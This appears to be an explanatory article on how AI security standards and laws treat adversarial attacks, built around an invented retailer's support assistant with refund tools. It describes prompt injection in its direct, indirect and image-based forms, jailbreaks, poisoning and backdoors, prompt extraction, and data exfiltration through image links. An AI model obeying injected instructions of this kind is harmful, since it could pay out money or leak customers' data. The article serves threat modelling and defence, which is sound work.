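# Adversarial robustness and threat modelling in AI readiness frameworks, with requirements for APIs and plugins

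## What AI readiness frameworks are and which attacks they address

An AI readiness framework is a standard, control catalogue, certification scheme or law that people use to judge whether an AI system is fit to deploy. The term has no agreed definition. Some people use it to mean an organisation's readiness to take up AI, such as whether it has the budget, skills and data. Others mean the readiness of a particular system, including how it behaves under attack. Their work relies on a threat model, which is a structured account of who might attack the system, what they could target, how they would do it and what would result. It also relies on some measure of adversarial robustness, which is how well the system keeps behaving as intended when someone crafts inputs to make it fail.

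Surveys of organisational readiness are of little help with attacks. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) cites typical figures: 69 percent of companies rank AI as a top IT budget priority, 33 percent have a formal plan to guide employees through the change, and 29 percent say they are fully equipped against AI threats. The last figure reflects companies' confidence in their own security. A company whose chatbot has never been attacked can answer "yes" in good faith, and the answer doesn't identify any attacks, controls or tests. An assessor has to look for those in the security documents.

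### What each document is for

Security documents for AI do several different jobs, and it is easy to use one of them for a job it cannot do.

Attack taxonomies classify what attackers do. MITRE ATLAS, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, catalogues attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published another taxonomy, AI 100-2, in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal (to break availability, integrity or privacy, or to get round restrictions on misuse) and by what the attacker must control to reach that goal (NIST, 2025). It does not claim to be exhaustive and leaves conventional attacks on the surrounding platform to other taxonomies, so a system that resists every attack in it could still be compromised with a stolen administrator password.

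Risk lists rank dangers by importance. The best known come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation. OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs) in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the first five, in order, as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and data or model poisoning. The remaining five, also in order, are unbounded consumption (use of the model without adequate limits on volume or cost), misinformation, exposure of hidden context such as the developer's instructions, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many systems store text for searching), and careless handling of the model's output.

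OWASP ranks prompt injection first, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), it would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked by raw incident counts. OWASP says this is because teams fight injection hard, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger. The ranking is best taken as expert judgement that OWASP has compared with incident data. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. It has a firmer claim to attention because the harm depends on what the system can do, regardless of why the model went wrong.

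A list of ten risks doesn't define a pass mark, but baseline standards come closer by setting minimum requirements, as in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (TS 104 223), from the European standards body ETSI. Verification standards go further and give a reviewer items to check one at a time. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* recommends the foundation's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) to anyone who wants to assess or audit an application. AISVS is a checklist with three levels of verification, whereas OWASP describes a top ten as an awareness tool that is deliberately incomplete.

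Certifications add an outside auditor. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, the auditor certifies a management system. The certificate is evidence of how a company runs its AI work, not proof that a particular chatbot withstands attack. Finally, laws impose duties that the company did not choose. OWASP gives the EU AI Act as an example of regulation that focuses on outcomes, whereas a standard such as ISO/IEC 27001 focuses on controls. Under outcome-focused regulation, a company must be able to show that it has reduced its risks sufficiently, and having the expected controls in place may not be enough.

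No single document covers the whole field. Chang and colleagues compared ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists along seven dimensions and found gaps in all of them, notably in multimodal systems (those that handle images, audio or video as well as text). The comparison calls for some caution because Cisco drew it up and gave its own framework a "yes" on all seven dimensions. The "no" for OWASP on multimodal coverage also looks too harsh, because OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* had already warned of instructions hidden in images that accompany harmless text. Still, the gaps are real enough that OWASP mapped its 2026 list to nine other frameworks and taxonomies.

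### A customer-support assistant

The example throughout is an invented customer-support assistant on an online retailer's website. Customers chat with it and can send photos, such as a picture of a crushed parcel. It also processes e-mail sent to the support address, including attachments. The assistant has two tools, one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call; older texts say "plugin". The assistant therefore takes in text and pictures from strangers while it has access to personal data and the retailer's money.

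### The path of a request

Suppose a customer sends a photo of a broken mug and asks for a refund.

1. The message and the photo arrive at the AI-facing endpoint, the network address at which people or programs send requests to the model. Software at the endpoint can check who is calling and how often.
2. The application places a system prompt ahead of the message. This is the developer's standing text: what the assistant is for, what tone to take, when a refund is due.
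3. The application searches the retailer's help pages and past correspondence and adds the passages that match the request. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The customer sees only the question, while the model also receives whatever the search picked out.
4. The model takes all of this as one sequence and generates a continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In many models that accept images, a component turns the photo into numbers that join the same sequence.
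5. The continuation may be a tool call: structured text that names a function and its arguments, such as an order lookup with an order number. Ordinary software then executes the call.
6. The tool's reply goes back into the sequence and the model runs again, perhaps this time producing a call to the refund tool. A system that repeats this loop to get a task done is an agent.
7. The final text goes out to the customer's browser or mailbox. If the browser renders links or markup in that text, the output can carry an attack of its own.

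An e-mail takes much the same path, but sending one requires no login, so anyone who knows the support address can add text to the model's input.

The path also shows why OWASP warns against treating "the AI" as one component. A test result for the model at step 4 does not automatically hold for the retrieval at step 3 or the tools at step 5. According to OWASP, the supplier of a hosted model runs the model and its servers, but the customer is still responsible for the security of the application, prompts, retrieved data, identities, tool permissions, output handling and monitoring.

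### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

By step 4, the developer's rules, the customer's words, the help pages and the attachments form a single sequence. SQL injection is an older, similar problem. An attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a carelessly written application passes them to the database, which executes them. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command.

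A language model has no separate slot of that sort. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He writes that inside the model there is only ever the "next token", and concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

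Modern chat systems mark which text comes from the developer and which from the user, and developers train models to give the developer's text priority. This helps, but the markers are themselves part of the sequence, and the model only learned the priority in training. Unlike a database engine, which follows its rule every time, the model follows the priority for most inputs, and attackers look for the exceptions. David C describes such methods as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that does not have it.

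NIST's taxonomy likens the lack of separate channels for data and instructions to the flaw behind SQL injection, a comparison that David C calls dangerous. I don't think the two sources really disagree about the cause.

The two agree about why the attack works but disagree about whether the fix for SQL injection offers any guidance. David C, who says it does not, has the stronger argument, because that fix relies on the separation that a language model lacks.

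He proposes a different comparison, the "confused deputy", which is a privileged component that a less privileged party induces to act on its behalf. The assistant fits this description well because it can issue refunds, which a customer cannot do, and the customer's words are part of the sequence that determines whether it issues one.

Cryptographers can prove some schemes secure under stated conditions. NIST points out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that developers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice. Evidence of adversarial robustness therefore comes mainly from tests, and a new attack can overturn it.

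### The attacks

Prompt injection is input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer, operator or user. The developer creates or adapts the system, and the operator deploys and runs it; one organisation can be both. The term dates from 2022, and its meaning has changed since. SC Media reports that OWASP tied it closely to jailbreaks in 2023, and by 2025 distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect forms and included images and other media.

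In direct prompt injection, the user types or uploads the instructions. A customer might tell the assistant that it is in test mode and should refund an order without checking it.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the system reads, such as an e-mail, a web page or a tool's reply. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV instructing the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. The attacker needs no access to the system, and NIST observes that the person harmed is often the system's user.

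Multimodal prompt injection places instructions in an image, audio or video, and it can be direct or indirect. A customer can upload a photo with faint lettering in one corner, or a stranger can e-mail the same picture as an attachment. NIST's glossary and OWASP's threat matrix both list direct and indirect prompt injection but have no separate entry for the multimodal form. An assessor who only copies the matrix's rows could leave the photo upload out of the threat model.

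NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's own user tries to get around restrictions on what the model may produce, for example by persuading an assistant to write malware. Persuading the assistant to issue an undeserved refund is prompt injection, which need not produce any forbidden text, although a single message can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

Evasion means altering an input so that a model produces a wrong output, often with changes too small for a person to notice. NIST cites altered stop signs that image classifiers labelled as speed limit signs. OWASP distinguishes evasion, in which the attacker crafts data, from prompt injection, in which the attacker crafts instructions. If the retailer used an image classifier to confirm damage, a customer could edit a photo of an intact mug until the classifier labelled it broken.

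In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training data to change what the model learns. This can create a backdoor, which has no effect until a chosen word or pattern appears in the input. OWASP also applies the word "poisoning" to documents that a system retrieves while running, so a report of poisoning may concern either the assistant's training data or the help pages it searches at step 3.

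Model extraction uses queries to recover details of a model's architecture or parameters. NIST describes how Carlini and colleagues used only query access to recover previously unknown dimensions and one layer of production language models, up to symmetries. Prompt extraction targets the system prompt instead and looks easier. NIST reports that a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60 percent of prompts for certain models and datasets.

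In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data by feeding in a person's data and studying the details of the output. This would matter to the retailer if it had trained the model on old customer chats, because membership alone can reveal that someone was a customer and had complained. Even without such training, an attacker can similarly probe the retrieval index with queries designed to reveal which documents it holds.

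## Finding out which requirements apply and how binding they are

A requirement binds a company when a law imposes it, a contract the company has signed includes it, or a certificate the company wants depends on it. Most documents about attacks on AI do not bind the retailer. The strictness of the wording does not determine whether a requirement is binding. A voluntary standard can be full of "shall", but each "shall" applies only to someone who claims to conform. A law can carry fines even if it leaves a good deal to judgement.

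An assessor who distinguishes how binding a requirement is from how it is worded can narrow down which requirements apply by asking where the system operates, in which sector, what role the company plays and how much harm the system could do.

### Place, sector, role and risk

Which laws apply depends on location. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers systems put into service in the EU, wherever the supplier of the underlying model is based. A Japanese operator would look first at guidance from Japan's ministries.

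Further laws can apply in some sectors, and the sector often determines which certificate buyers ask for. For example, a hospital's procurement department may already know HITRUST, a US certification body with a long record in health care. None of the texts below is specific to online retail.

Role causes the most confusion, because a company can be a developer without training a model. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) defines a developer as anyone responsible for creating or adapting an AI model or system. The retailer did not train its model, but it built a system around it by writing the system prompt, connecting the search over its help pages and giving the model a refund tool. It therefore cannot leave every developer duty to the company that trained the model. Because it also runs the system, it is a system operator too. If it had bought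 a finished assistant and just switched it on, it would probably be only an operator.

Other publishers have different names for the retailer's position. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) describe an "application provider" as a company that builds end-user applications on top of models. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* are for organisations that use AI services. HITRUST uses the term "AI application provider". Under the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, and a "deployer" is one that uses a system under its authority. In everyday speech, "the provider" usually means the model's supplier, so a contract that assigns duties to "the provider" without defining the term could assign them to the wrong company.

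In a borderline case from HITRUST, staff at a job board paste CVs into a commercial chatbot by hand, following standard prompts. The job board has an AI-enabled process but no AI system of its own, and HITRUST would not certify it. But a software vendor that calls a model from its own product counts as a provider, even if it has never fine-tuned the model.

Risk comes last because the texts measure it differently. Under the AI Act, it is a legal category that depends mainly on the system's purpose. In OWASP it depends on the data and the consequences, and in HITRUST it depends on the type of model the system uses and how confidential its data is. An assistant can therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category and still need more than OWASP's baseline.

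### Duties under EU law

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article then lists attacks that technical measures have to address "where appropriate":

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components;
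- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws (strictly a weakness, although the article puts it in the same list).

Prompt injection does not appear by name. A lawyer could class it as an input designed to make the model err, and the general duty to resist third parties seems to cover a stranger who hides instructions in an e-mail. A customer who types an injection into the chat is a harder case, because the customer is authorised to use the system but not to change the refund rules. Leaving direct prompt injection out of a threat model because of that ambiguity would be unwise.

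Article 15 also sets no numerical limit on how many attacks may succeed, so the provider has to decide what is appropriate and be able to defend that decision.

The two main groups of high-risk systems are uses that the Act lists in an annex, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products that already come under certain EU safety laws. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the listed uses. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

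Companies would normally show that they meet such a broad duty by following a harmonised standard. Once the European Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard, prEN 18282, for the cybersecurity part of Article 15. In a conformity assessment guide that predates the Omnibus, AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, described the harmonised standards as still awaiting approval. The guide's recommendations are not legally binding. Until the Commission publishes a reference, a provider has to show directly that its system meets Article 15.

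ETSI's EN 304 223 is a European Standard on AI security that went through a formal European approval procedure, but it is not the missing standard. ETSI lists the AI Act only among its informative references and includes no table linking provisions to articles of the Act. Conformity with EN 304 223 is good evidence of care but creates no legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

For many customer-facing systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matters sooner than Article 15 of the AI Act because it already applies. Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, whether or not the software uses AI. An assistant that reveals one customer's orders to another could therefore put its operator in breach of EU law even if the assistant isn't classed as high-risk.

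### How ETSI separates duties from advice

EN 304 223 is the most useful general list of requirements for a company that no AI-specific security law covers. ETSI first published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and issued the European Standard (version 2.1.1) in December. The standard has 13 principles, each with numbered provisions, across five phases from secure design to secure end of life. Most principles name the groups primarily responsible. The standard covers generative AI but not systems that academics build only for research and will not deploy.

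In ETSI documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI bans "must" except in direct quotations, so readers don't have to guess whether it is stronger than "shall". A company that claims conformity has to satisfy every "shall" that applies to it. It can depart from a "should", but an assessor will reasonably ask why.

The choice between "shall" and "should" can make a large practical difference. System operators "shall" log system and user actions but only "should" analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches, so a company could conform without anyone reading its logs. Operators "shall" test before deployment but only "should" use independent testers. Developers and operators "shall" analyse threats, but the sentence that names particular attacks uses "should". Those attacks are data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion, which means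 inferring sensitive training data from a model's outputs. Prompt injection is absent from that sentence too, and ETSI mentions its indirect form only in the introduction.

A company that adopts EN 304 223 as an internal rule can make selected recommendations mandatory. Log analysis seems an obvious candidate for an assistant that pays out money. The internal rule should record each change as the company's own decision, because an outside assessor can't fail the company against ETSI's text for ignoring a recommendation.

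One "shall" provision requires developers and operators to design and build their systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and AI failures. ETSI defines an adversarial attack broadly enough to include prompt injection. No one can prove that a language model will resist every such input, so conformity would be impossible if the provision were read literally. ETSI also acknowledges, under principle 3, that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. The sensible reading is that developers and operators must design for resistance and show evidence of that work, although this still gives assessors no pass mark.

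National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish EN 304 223 as a national standard or endorse it, and to withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Slovenia acted early, and its catalogue entry for the ETSI text gives 6 January 2026 as the publication date. These deadlines apply to standards bodies and do not set a date by which a retailer must conform, and national adoption does not turn a standard into a law.

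ETSI has surrounded the standard with companion documents, which have different uses:

- TR 104 128 is a guide with implementation examples. It helps a company that does not know what a provision looks like in practice.
- TS 104 216 deals with how to assess conformity with the provisions. Wired-Gov, a British government news service, reported in January 2026 that it was still in development.
- TR 104 159 is to focus on the risks of generative AI, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*.
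- TS 104 008, which ETSI (2026) announced in January, is a method for automated, continuous conformity assessment. It supports the AI Act's duties to monitor systems already on the market and covers quality, safety and governance as well as security.

TS 104 216 matters most to a company that wants to claim conformity. Without an agreed assessment method, two competent assessors can read the same "shall" and ask for different evidence, so the company should agree the evidence with its assessor in advance and write it down. EN 304 223 lists TR 104 128 and TS 104 216 as informative references, so conformity with the standard does not depend on either.

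Wired-Gov also reported that the UK would soon update its Code of Practice on AI Cyber Security to match the European Standard, which builds on that code. A British operator who follows the UK code may therefore end up with much the same list of requirements.

### OWASP's checklist and its levels

ETSI's provisions are broad. A reviewer with access to a running system needs narrower requirements, such as those in AISVS, OWASP's verification checklist. OWASP intends every AISVS requirement to be testable. One requirement is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A reviewer can ask for the schedule, look at the credentials and decide whether the system meets the requirement. OWASP's research wiki describes the threat behind each requirement and suggests audit steps and evidence.

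Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. They run from training data to monitoring, with separate chapters on input validation, agents, adversarial robustness and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which AI applications find and call tools on separate servers. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels:

- Level 1 is the baseline for every AI application, including internal tools.
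- Level 2 is for production systems, customer-facing AI and systems that process personal data.
- Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, regulated industries and other high-value targets.

OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least Level 2. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* also treats Level 2 as the default and recommends Level 3 where business impact, regulatory exposure or pressure from attackers justifies it. Beard works for LRQA, which sells assurance services, and so has an interest in more verification. Beard is still right that a board can approve an AI policy without anyone having checked which tools an agent can call.

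In June 2026, Sulin, Memisyazici and colleagues (2026), who lead the checklist project, advertised a conference talk on a standard with more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters. The stable version has fewer than half as many requirements. It isn't clear from the count alone which requirements OWASP merged and which it dropped, so it isn't safe to assume that an item from a draft survives under a new number.

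The AISVS working draft has the same version number as the stable release. A copy from the AISVS Project (2025) is labelled "Version 1.0 (Working Draft)", so a supplier can truthfully write "assessed against AISVS 1.0" and mean the draft, which has a different list of requirements. OWASP locks the folder of each stable release and recommends identifiers that start with the version, such as v1.0-C9.4.3. The next minor version, 1.01, is already in progress. A contract should cite the stable release and use the full identifiers.

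OWASP designed AISVS to be used with other documents. AISVS leaves governance to standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and does not define a method for assessing risk. It is voluntary, but OWASP suggests using its requirements in procurement. Voluntary checklists usually become binding this way, because the supplier must meet any requirement that the buyer includes in a signed contract. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) released a separate Agent Control Standard in September 2026, which contract drafters should not confuse with the AISVS chapter on agents.

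### Certificates for a particular system

A company may want a certificate to show its customers. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation, while AIUC-1 and HITRUST's AI security certification cover a deployed system, though their assessments differ in scope.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. It has six domains: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the version labelled 2026-01, while *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* gives "50+". This small difference is a reason to ask which version a certificate refers to.

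In AIUC-1, "mandatory" means required for the certificate. A third-party copy of the control *Prevent AI endpoint scraping*, on myctrl.tools, marks it as mandatory, sets a frequency of every 12 months and lists typical evidence, such as a screenshot of an anomaly detection system or a configuration file.

Certification combines an audit with technical tests. Under the arrangement Schellman (2026) announced, the audit firm collects evidence, while AIUC runs the technical evaluation, using thousands of adversarial scenarios, and issues the certificate. Testing of the agent's behaviour continues every quarter. AIUC gave another audit firm, Sensiba (2026), full accreditation after it completed a supervised audit of Cresta, a customer-service AI platform. Buyers should know before relying on a certificate that AIUC accredits the auditors, tests the agents and awards the certificates. A European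 company can have BSI, the British standards and certification company, do the operational part of the audit, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page.

HITRUST is a better fit for a company whose buyers want assurance about the whole IT platform. It sells its AI assessment only as an addition to one of its general security assessments. The HITRUST notice calls the result ai1 when the general assessment is an e1 or i1, and ai2 when it is an r2, which the consultancy Tevora describes as the more rigorous option. The AI certificate is valid for one year with e1 or i1 and two years with r2.

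HITRUST sets 27 AI requirements for a rule-based system, 36 for a predictive model and 41 for a generative model. Using confidential data in training, tuning or retrieval adds three more, on encryption, data minimisation and model robustness. A confidential model design adds two, but those also concern encryption and data minimisation, which seems to be why HITRUST gives the maximum as 44 and not 46.

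HITRUST lets a company that uses another company's model reuse some of the supplier's assessment results, which it calls inheritance. Of the 44 requirements, four are fully inheritable and 21 partly. The supplier must take part in HITRUST's inheritance programme and have a suitable assessment that covers the requirements. HITRUST also describes its certification as a complement to compliance with the AI Act, since it covers security but not most of the Act's requirements on fundamental rights, safety and ethics.

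### Official guidance from Japan and the United States

Some official texts create no legal duty and offer no certificate. In March 2026, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published *AI のセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン*, a guideline on technical measures for securing AI, for developers and companies that provide AI systems or services to others. The ministry presents the measures as examples from which each organisation can choose what is reasonable in its situation, and states that the guideline does not settle who is responsible for a given threat.

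The guideline concentrates on prompt injection and denial of service because an attacker can attempt either by entering a prompt. It leaves out AI agents on the grounds that the technology is changing too fast to settle on a list of threats and measures. That limits its value for the retailer, even though one of its two worked examples is a chatbot for external users. That chatbot fetches only public information from the internet. The main measures listed for it include safety training, a restrictive system prompt and filters on input, output and retrieved data, but not permission management, which appears only in the general list and in the other example, an internal chatbot. If the retailer copied the external chatbot example because it looks most like its own assistant, it would miss permission management, the most important control for a refund tool.

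Guidance can have legal effects without being binding. The ministry expects that a company which follows the measures and manages its secret data properly could meet Japan's requirement that trade secrets be kept secret, even if an AI system later leaked the data. To be protected as a trade secret, the information would still have to be useful and not publicly known.

In the United States, NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which applies the NIST Cybersecurity Framework to AI, in December 2025. Earlier that year it released a concept paper on control overlays, which would adapt SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use, to particular uses of AI. Neither text was final at that stage, so a contract that cites one should give the version's date and status. For a private company in the EU, both are reference material.

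The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is more developed. Version 1.1, with guidelines from June 2026, has 18 domains and separate advice for each role, which helps a retailer and its model supplier divide the work.

### The texts compared

The table shows what each text means for a private company in the EU. A contract can make any of the voluntary ones binding.

| Text | Force | Who must act | Proof of conformity |
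|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law for high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Mainly the provider of the system | Conformity assessment under the Act, with technical documentation |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Law, already in force | Companies that process personal data or have others process it for them | Records that show security appropriate to the risk |
| EN 304 223 (2.1.1) | Voluntary; "shall" binds those who claim conformity | Developers, system operators and data custodians | Evidence for each applicable "shall", by a method agreed with the assessor |
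| AISVS 1.0 | Voluntary | Whoever builds or runs the system | A yes or no for each requirement at the chosen level |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | The organisation | Certificate for the management system |
| AIUC-1 | Voluntary | The company with the AI agent | Audit, technical tests and certificate from AIUC |
| HITRUST ai1 or ai2 | Voluntary | Providers of deployed AI systems | Certificate attached to an e1, i1 or r2 |
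| Japan's guideline (March 2026) | Advice | Developers and providers | None defined |
| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Voluntary | Depends on the role | Evidence for each control |
| NIST's profile and overlays | Reference material | Whoever adopts them | None for the drafts |

### The retailer's list

Suppose the retailer is in the EU, built the assistant itself and reaches another company's model through an API.

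Whether the AI Act and the GDPR apply depends partly on location. Under the AI Act, the retailer is probably both the provider and the deployer of the assistant, because it put the system into service under its own name. Answering questions about orders and issuing refunds are not listed high-risk uses, so Article 15 does not apply, but the retailer must still tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. If the assistant began to assess whether customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, it would enter a listed high-risk area, and the retailer would have to prepare for the December 2027 deadline. The retailer should therefore record the assistant's intended purpose alongside its conclusion about which requirements apply, and review both whenever it adds a tool.

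The GDPR's security duty applies today because the assistant can look up orders. The duty doesn't specify what to build, so the retailer needs a more detailed text to show what "appropriate" security means for this system. EN 304 223 is a reasonable choice for the overall list of requirements, with AISVS Level 2 for the checks. The assistant meets two of OWASP's criteria for Level 2 because it is customer-facing and processes personal data. Applying all of Level 3 seems excessive for a shop that caps its refunds, but some Level 3 requirements could make sense for the refund tool.

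A certificate is optional, and shoppers are unlikely to ask for one. If the retailer later sells the assistant to other shops, AIUC-1 would give those shops evidence about the agent's behaviour, and HITRUST about the platform beneath it. All 44 HITRUST requirements would apply, because the assistant uses a generative model and retrieves past customer correspondence.

If the retailer uses someone else's model, some of ETSI's provisions fall to the supplier and new ones apply to the retailer. Only the supplier can document where the training data came from. The retailer shall carry out due diligence on the supplier and assess the AI-specific risks of the model as an external component. It shall also run its own evaluations of any released model it intends to use, rather than rely on the supplier's published results. If the model is poorly documented, the retailer shall justify its choice in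 writing, add mitigating controls and share the justification with the people who use the assistant. It shall also tell them before it updates the model, so the contract should require the supplier to give notice of changes.

ETSI also requires developers to manage the risk of functions that a system doesn't need. The retailer needs a model that accepts images because customers send photos of damaged goods. If the model also accepts audio, which the retailer doesn't need, blocking audio at the endpoint would remove one route for an attacker with almost no downside.

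## Writing the threat register: direct, indirect and multimodal prompt injection

A threat register is the list of threats that a threat model produces. Each row is a threat entry with its own attacker, route, impact, control, owner and test. ETSI requires developers and system operators to analyse threats but leaves the form of the analysis to them, so the retailer has to decide how many entries prompt injection needs. The frameworks don't require one entry each for the direct, indirect and multimodal forms, and three entries would be the wrong number for this assistant.

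### Drawing the system and its boundaries

The analysis begins with a diagram that shows each person, program and data store as a box and each flow of data as an arrow. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to draw the system as it actually runs, because design documents tend to simplify it. The team should find out how the application assembles the prompt, which outside sources it reads, which tools it can call, and where a person has to approve an action. For the retailer, the path of a request supplies most of the diagram. The engineers might add something that nobody wrote down, such as a feature that saves a summary of each chat and puts it into the customer's next one.

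The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, where data crosses from something the retailer does not control to something it does. In conventional software, a check at the boundary is often enough, since an order number either has the right format or doesn't. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), a threat modelling method for generative AI, tells analysts to tag "probabilistic trust boundaries" as well. The term suits the boundary around the model, where the same malicious message may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Microsoft treats the code that assembles the prompt as a security boundary, because that is where outside text joins the developer's text.

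The next step is to list the retailer's assets, which obviously include its money and its customers' order data. Microsoft warns that teams often neglect abstract assets such as trust. Customers trust e-mail from the retailer's support address, for example, so they would probably click a fraudulent link that a manipulated assistant sent from it. ETSI requires an asset inventory that includes dependencies between assets, which would show that the refund tool relies on what the order tool returns.

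Microsoft recommends deciding at this stage what the system must never do. The retailer might decide that the assistant must never refund a card other than the one used to pay for the order. Ordinary software can enforce that rule whatever the model generates.

To list the attackers, the analyst asks who can send something across each boundary and what they would gain. A logged-in customer may want an undeserved refund. A stranger who knows the support address may want another person's home address. Someone with access to a courier's system can write notes that the order tool later returns. Microsoft also includes accidents. A customer who means no harm might forward a long e-mail thread in which a shop assistant once wrote "please refund this in full", and the model might wrongly issue a refund.

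### Finding the threats

STRIDE is a long-established software checklist named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst checks for each one at every trust boundary. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz gave all six new meanings for AI.

| Threat | Ordinary meaning | Adaptation by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | Example in the assistant |
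|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A fake service poses as a trusted model and collects prompts | A stranger writes under a customer's e-mail address |
| Tampering | Altering data or code | Poisoning of training data or the model | Someone edits a help page that the assistant retrieves |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | No record links an output to its source | No log links a refund to the e-mail behind it |
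| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | Model inversion | The assistant mails one customer's order to another |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Inputs that use up computing resources | Huge attachments run up the model bill |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | Jailbreaks that bypass safety training | A customer obtains a refund that only staff may grant |

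The adapted meanings are useful alongside the ordinary ones but risky as a replacement. An analyst who looked only for model inversion under "information disclosure" would miss the simplest leak in this system, where the order tool returns the wrong person's order and the model passes it on. The new meaning of elevation of privilege is also too narrow. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz place indirect prompt injection there, as a way to bypass the model's alignment. But an assistant that wrongly pays a refund has acted as a confused deputy, which is elevation of privilege in the ordinary sense, without breaking any safety rule from its training.

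Checking for six threats at every boundary produces far more candidates than anyone can treat. OWASP narrows them down by asking whether the conditions for each threat exist in the system and whether its impact matters there. Direct prompt injection requires an attacker who can give the model input and a model whose output can do harm. Indirect prompt injection requires a system that inserts untrusted data into a prompt. The assistant meets both sets of conditions.

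OWASP also says a company can leave indirect injection untreated if it worries only about leaks and the system has no way to send data to an attacker, because the threat then remains theoretical. This exception does not cover the retailer, because its assistant answers e-mail. The assistant has all three parts of what OWASP calls the "lethal trifecta": a model that someone can manipulate, access to sensitive data and a means of sending that data out. Even without e-mail, the chat window might be enough to leak data. An attacker could get the model to include a link to an image on the attacker's server, with a customer's data in the address. The customer's browser would send the data when it fetched the image.

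### What the frameworks say about injection entries

None of the frameworks below requires three separate injection entries. Several distinguish direct from indirect injection, and one gives multimodal injection the same rank as the other two.

ETSI's standard does not name prompt injection among the attacks that threat modelling "should" cover, but it introduces its examples with "such as", which leaves room for others. An analysis of this assistant that omitted prompt injection would hardly satisfy the general duty to analyse threats. The provision on unneeded functions covers unused audio input but gives no guidance on how to list the photos that the retailer does use.

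The OWASP AI Exchange, an online guide to AI threats and controls, distinguishes direct from indirect injection most clearly. Its *Input threats* attributes direct injection to "a user" and indirect injection to "a third party". Each has its own section, and the indirect section adds a control, marking off untrusted data within the prompt. Multimodal injection has no section of its own. It is "direct when the attacker uploads or controls the multimodal input" and indirect when an application pulls the image in automatically.

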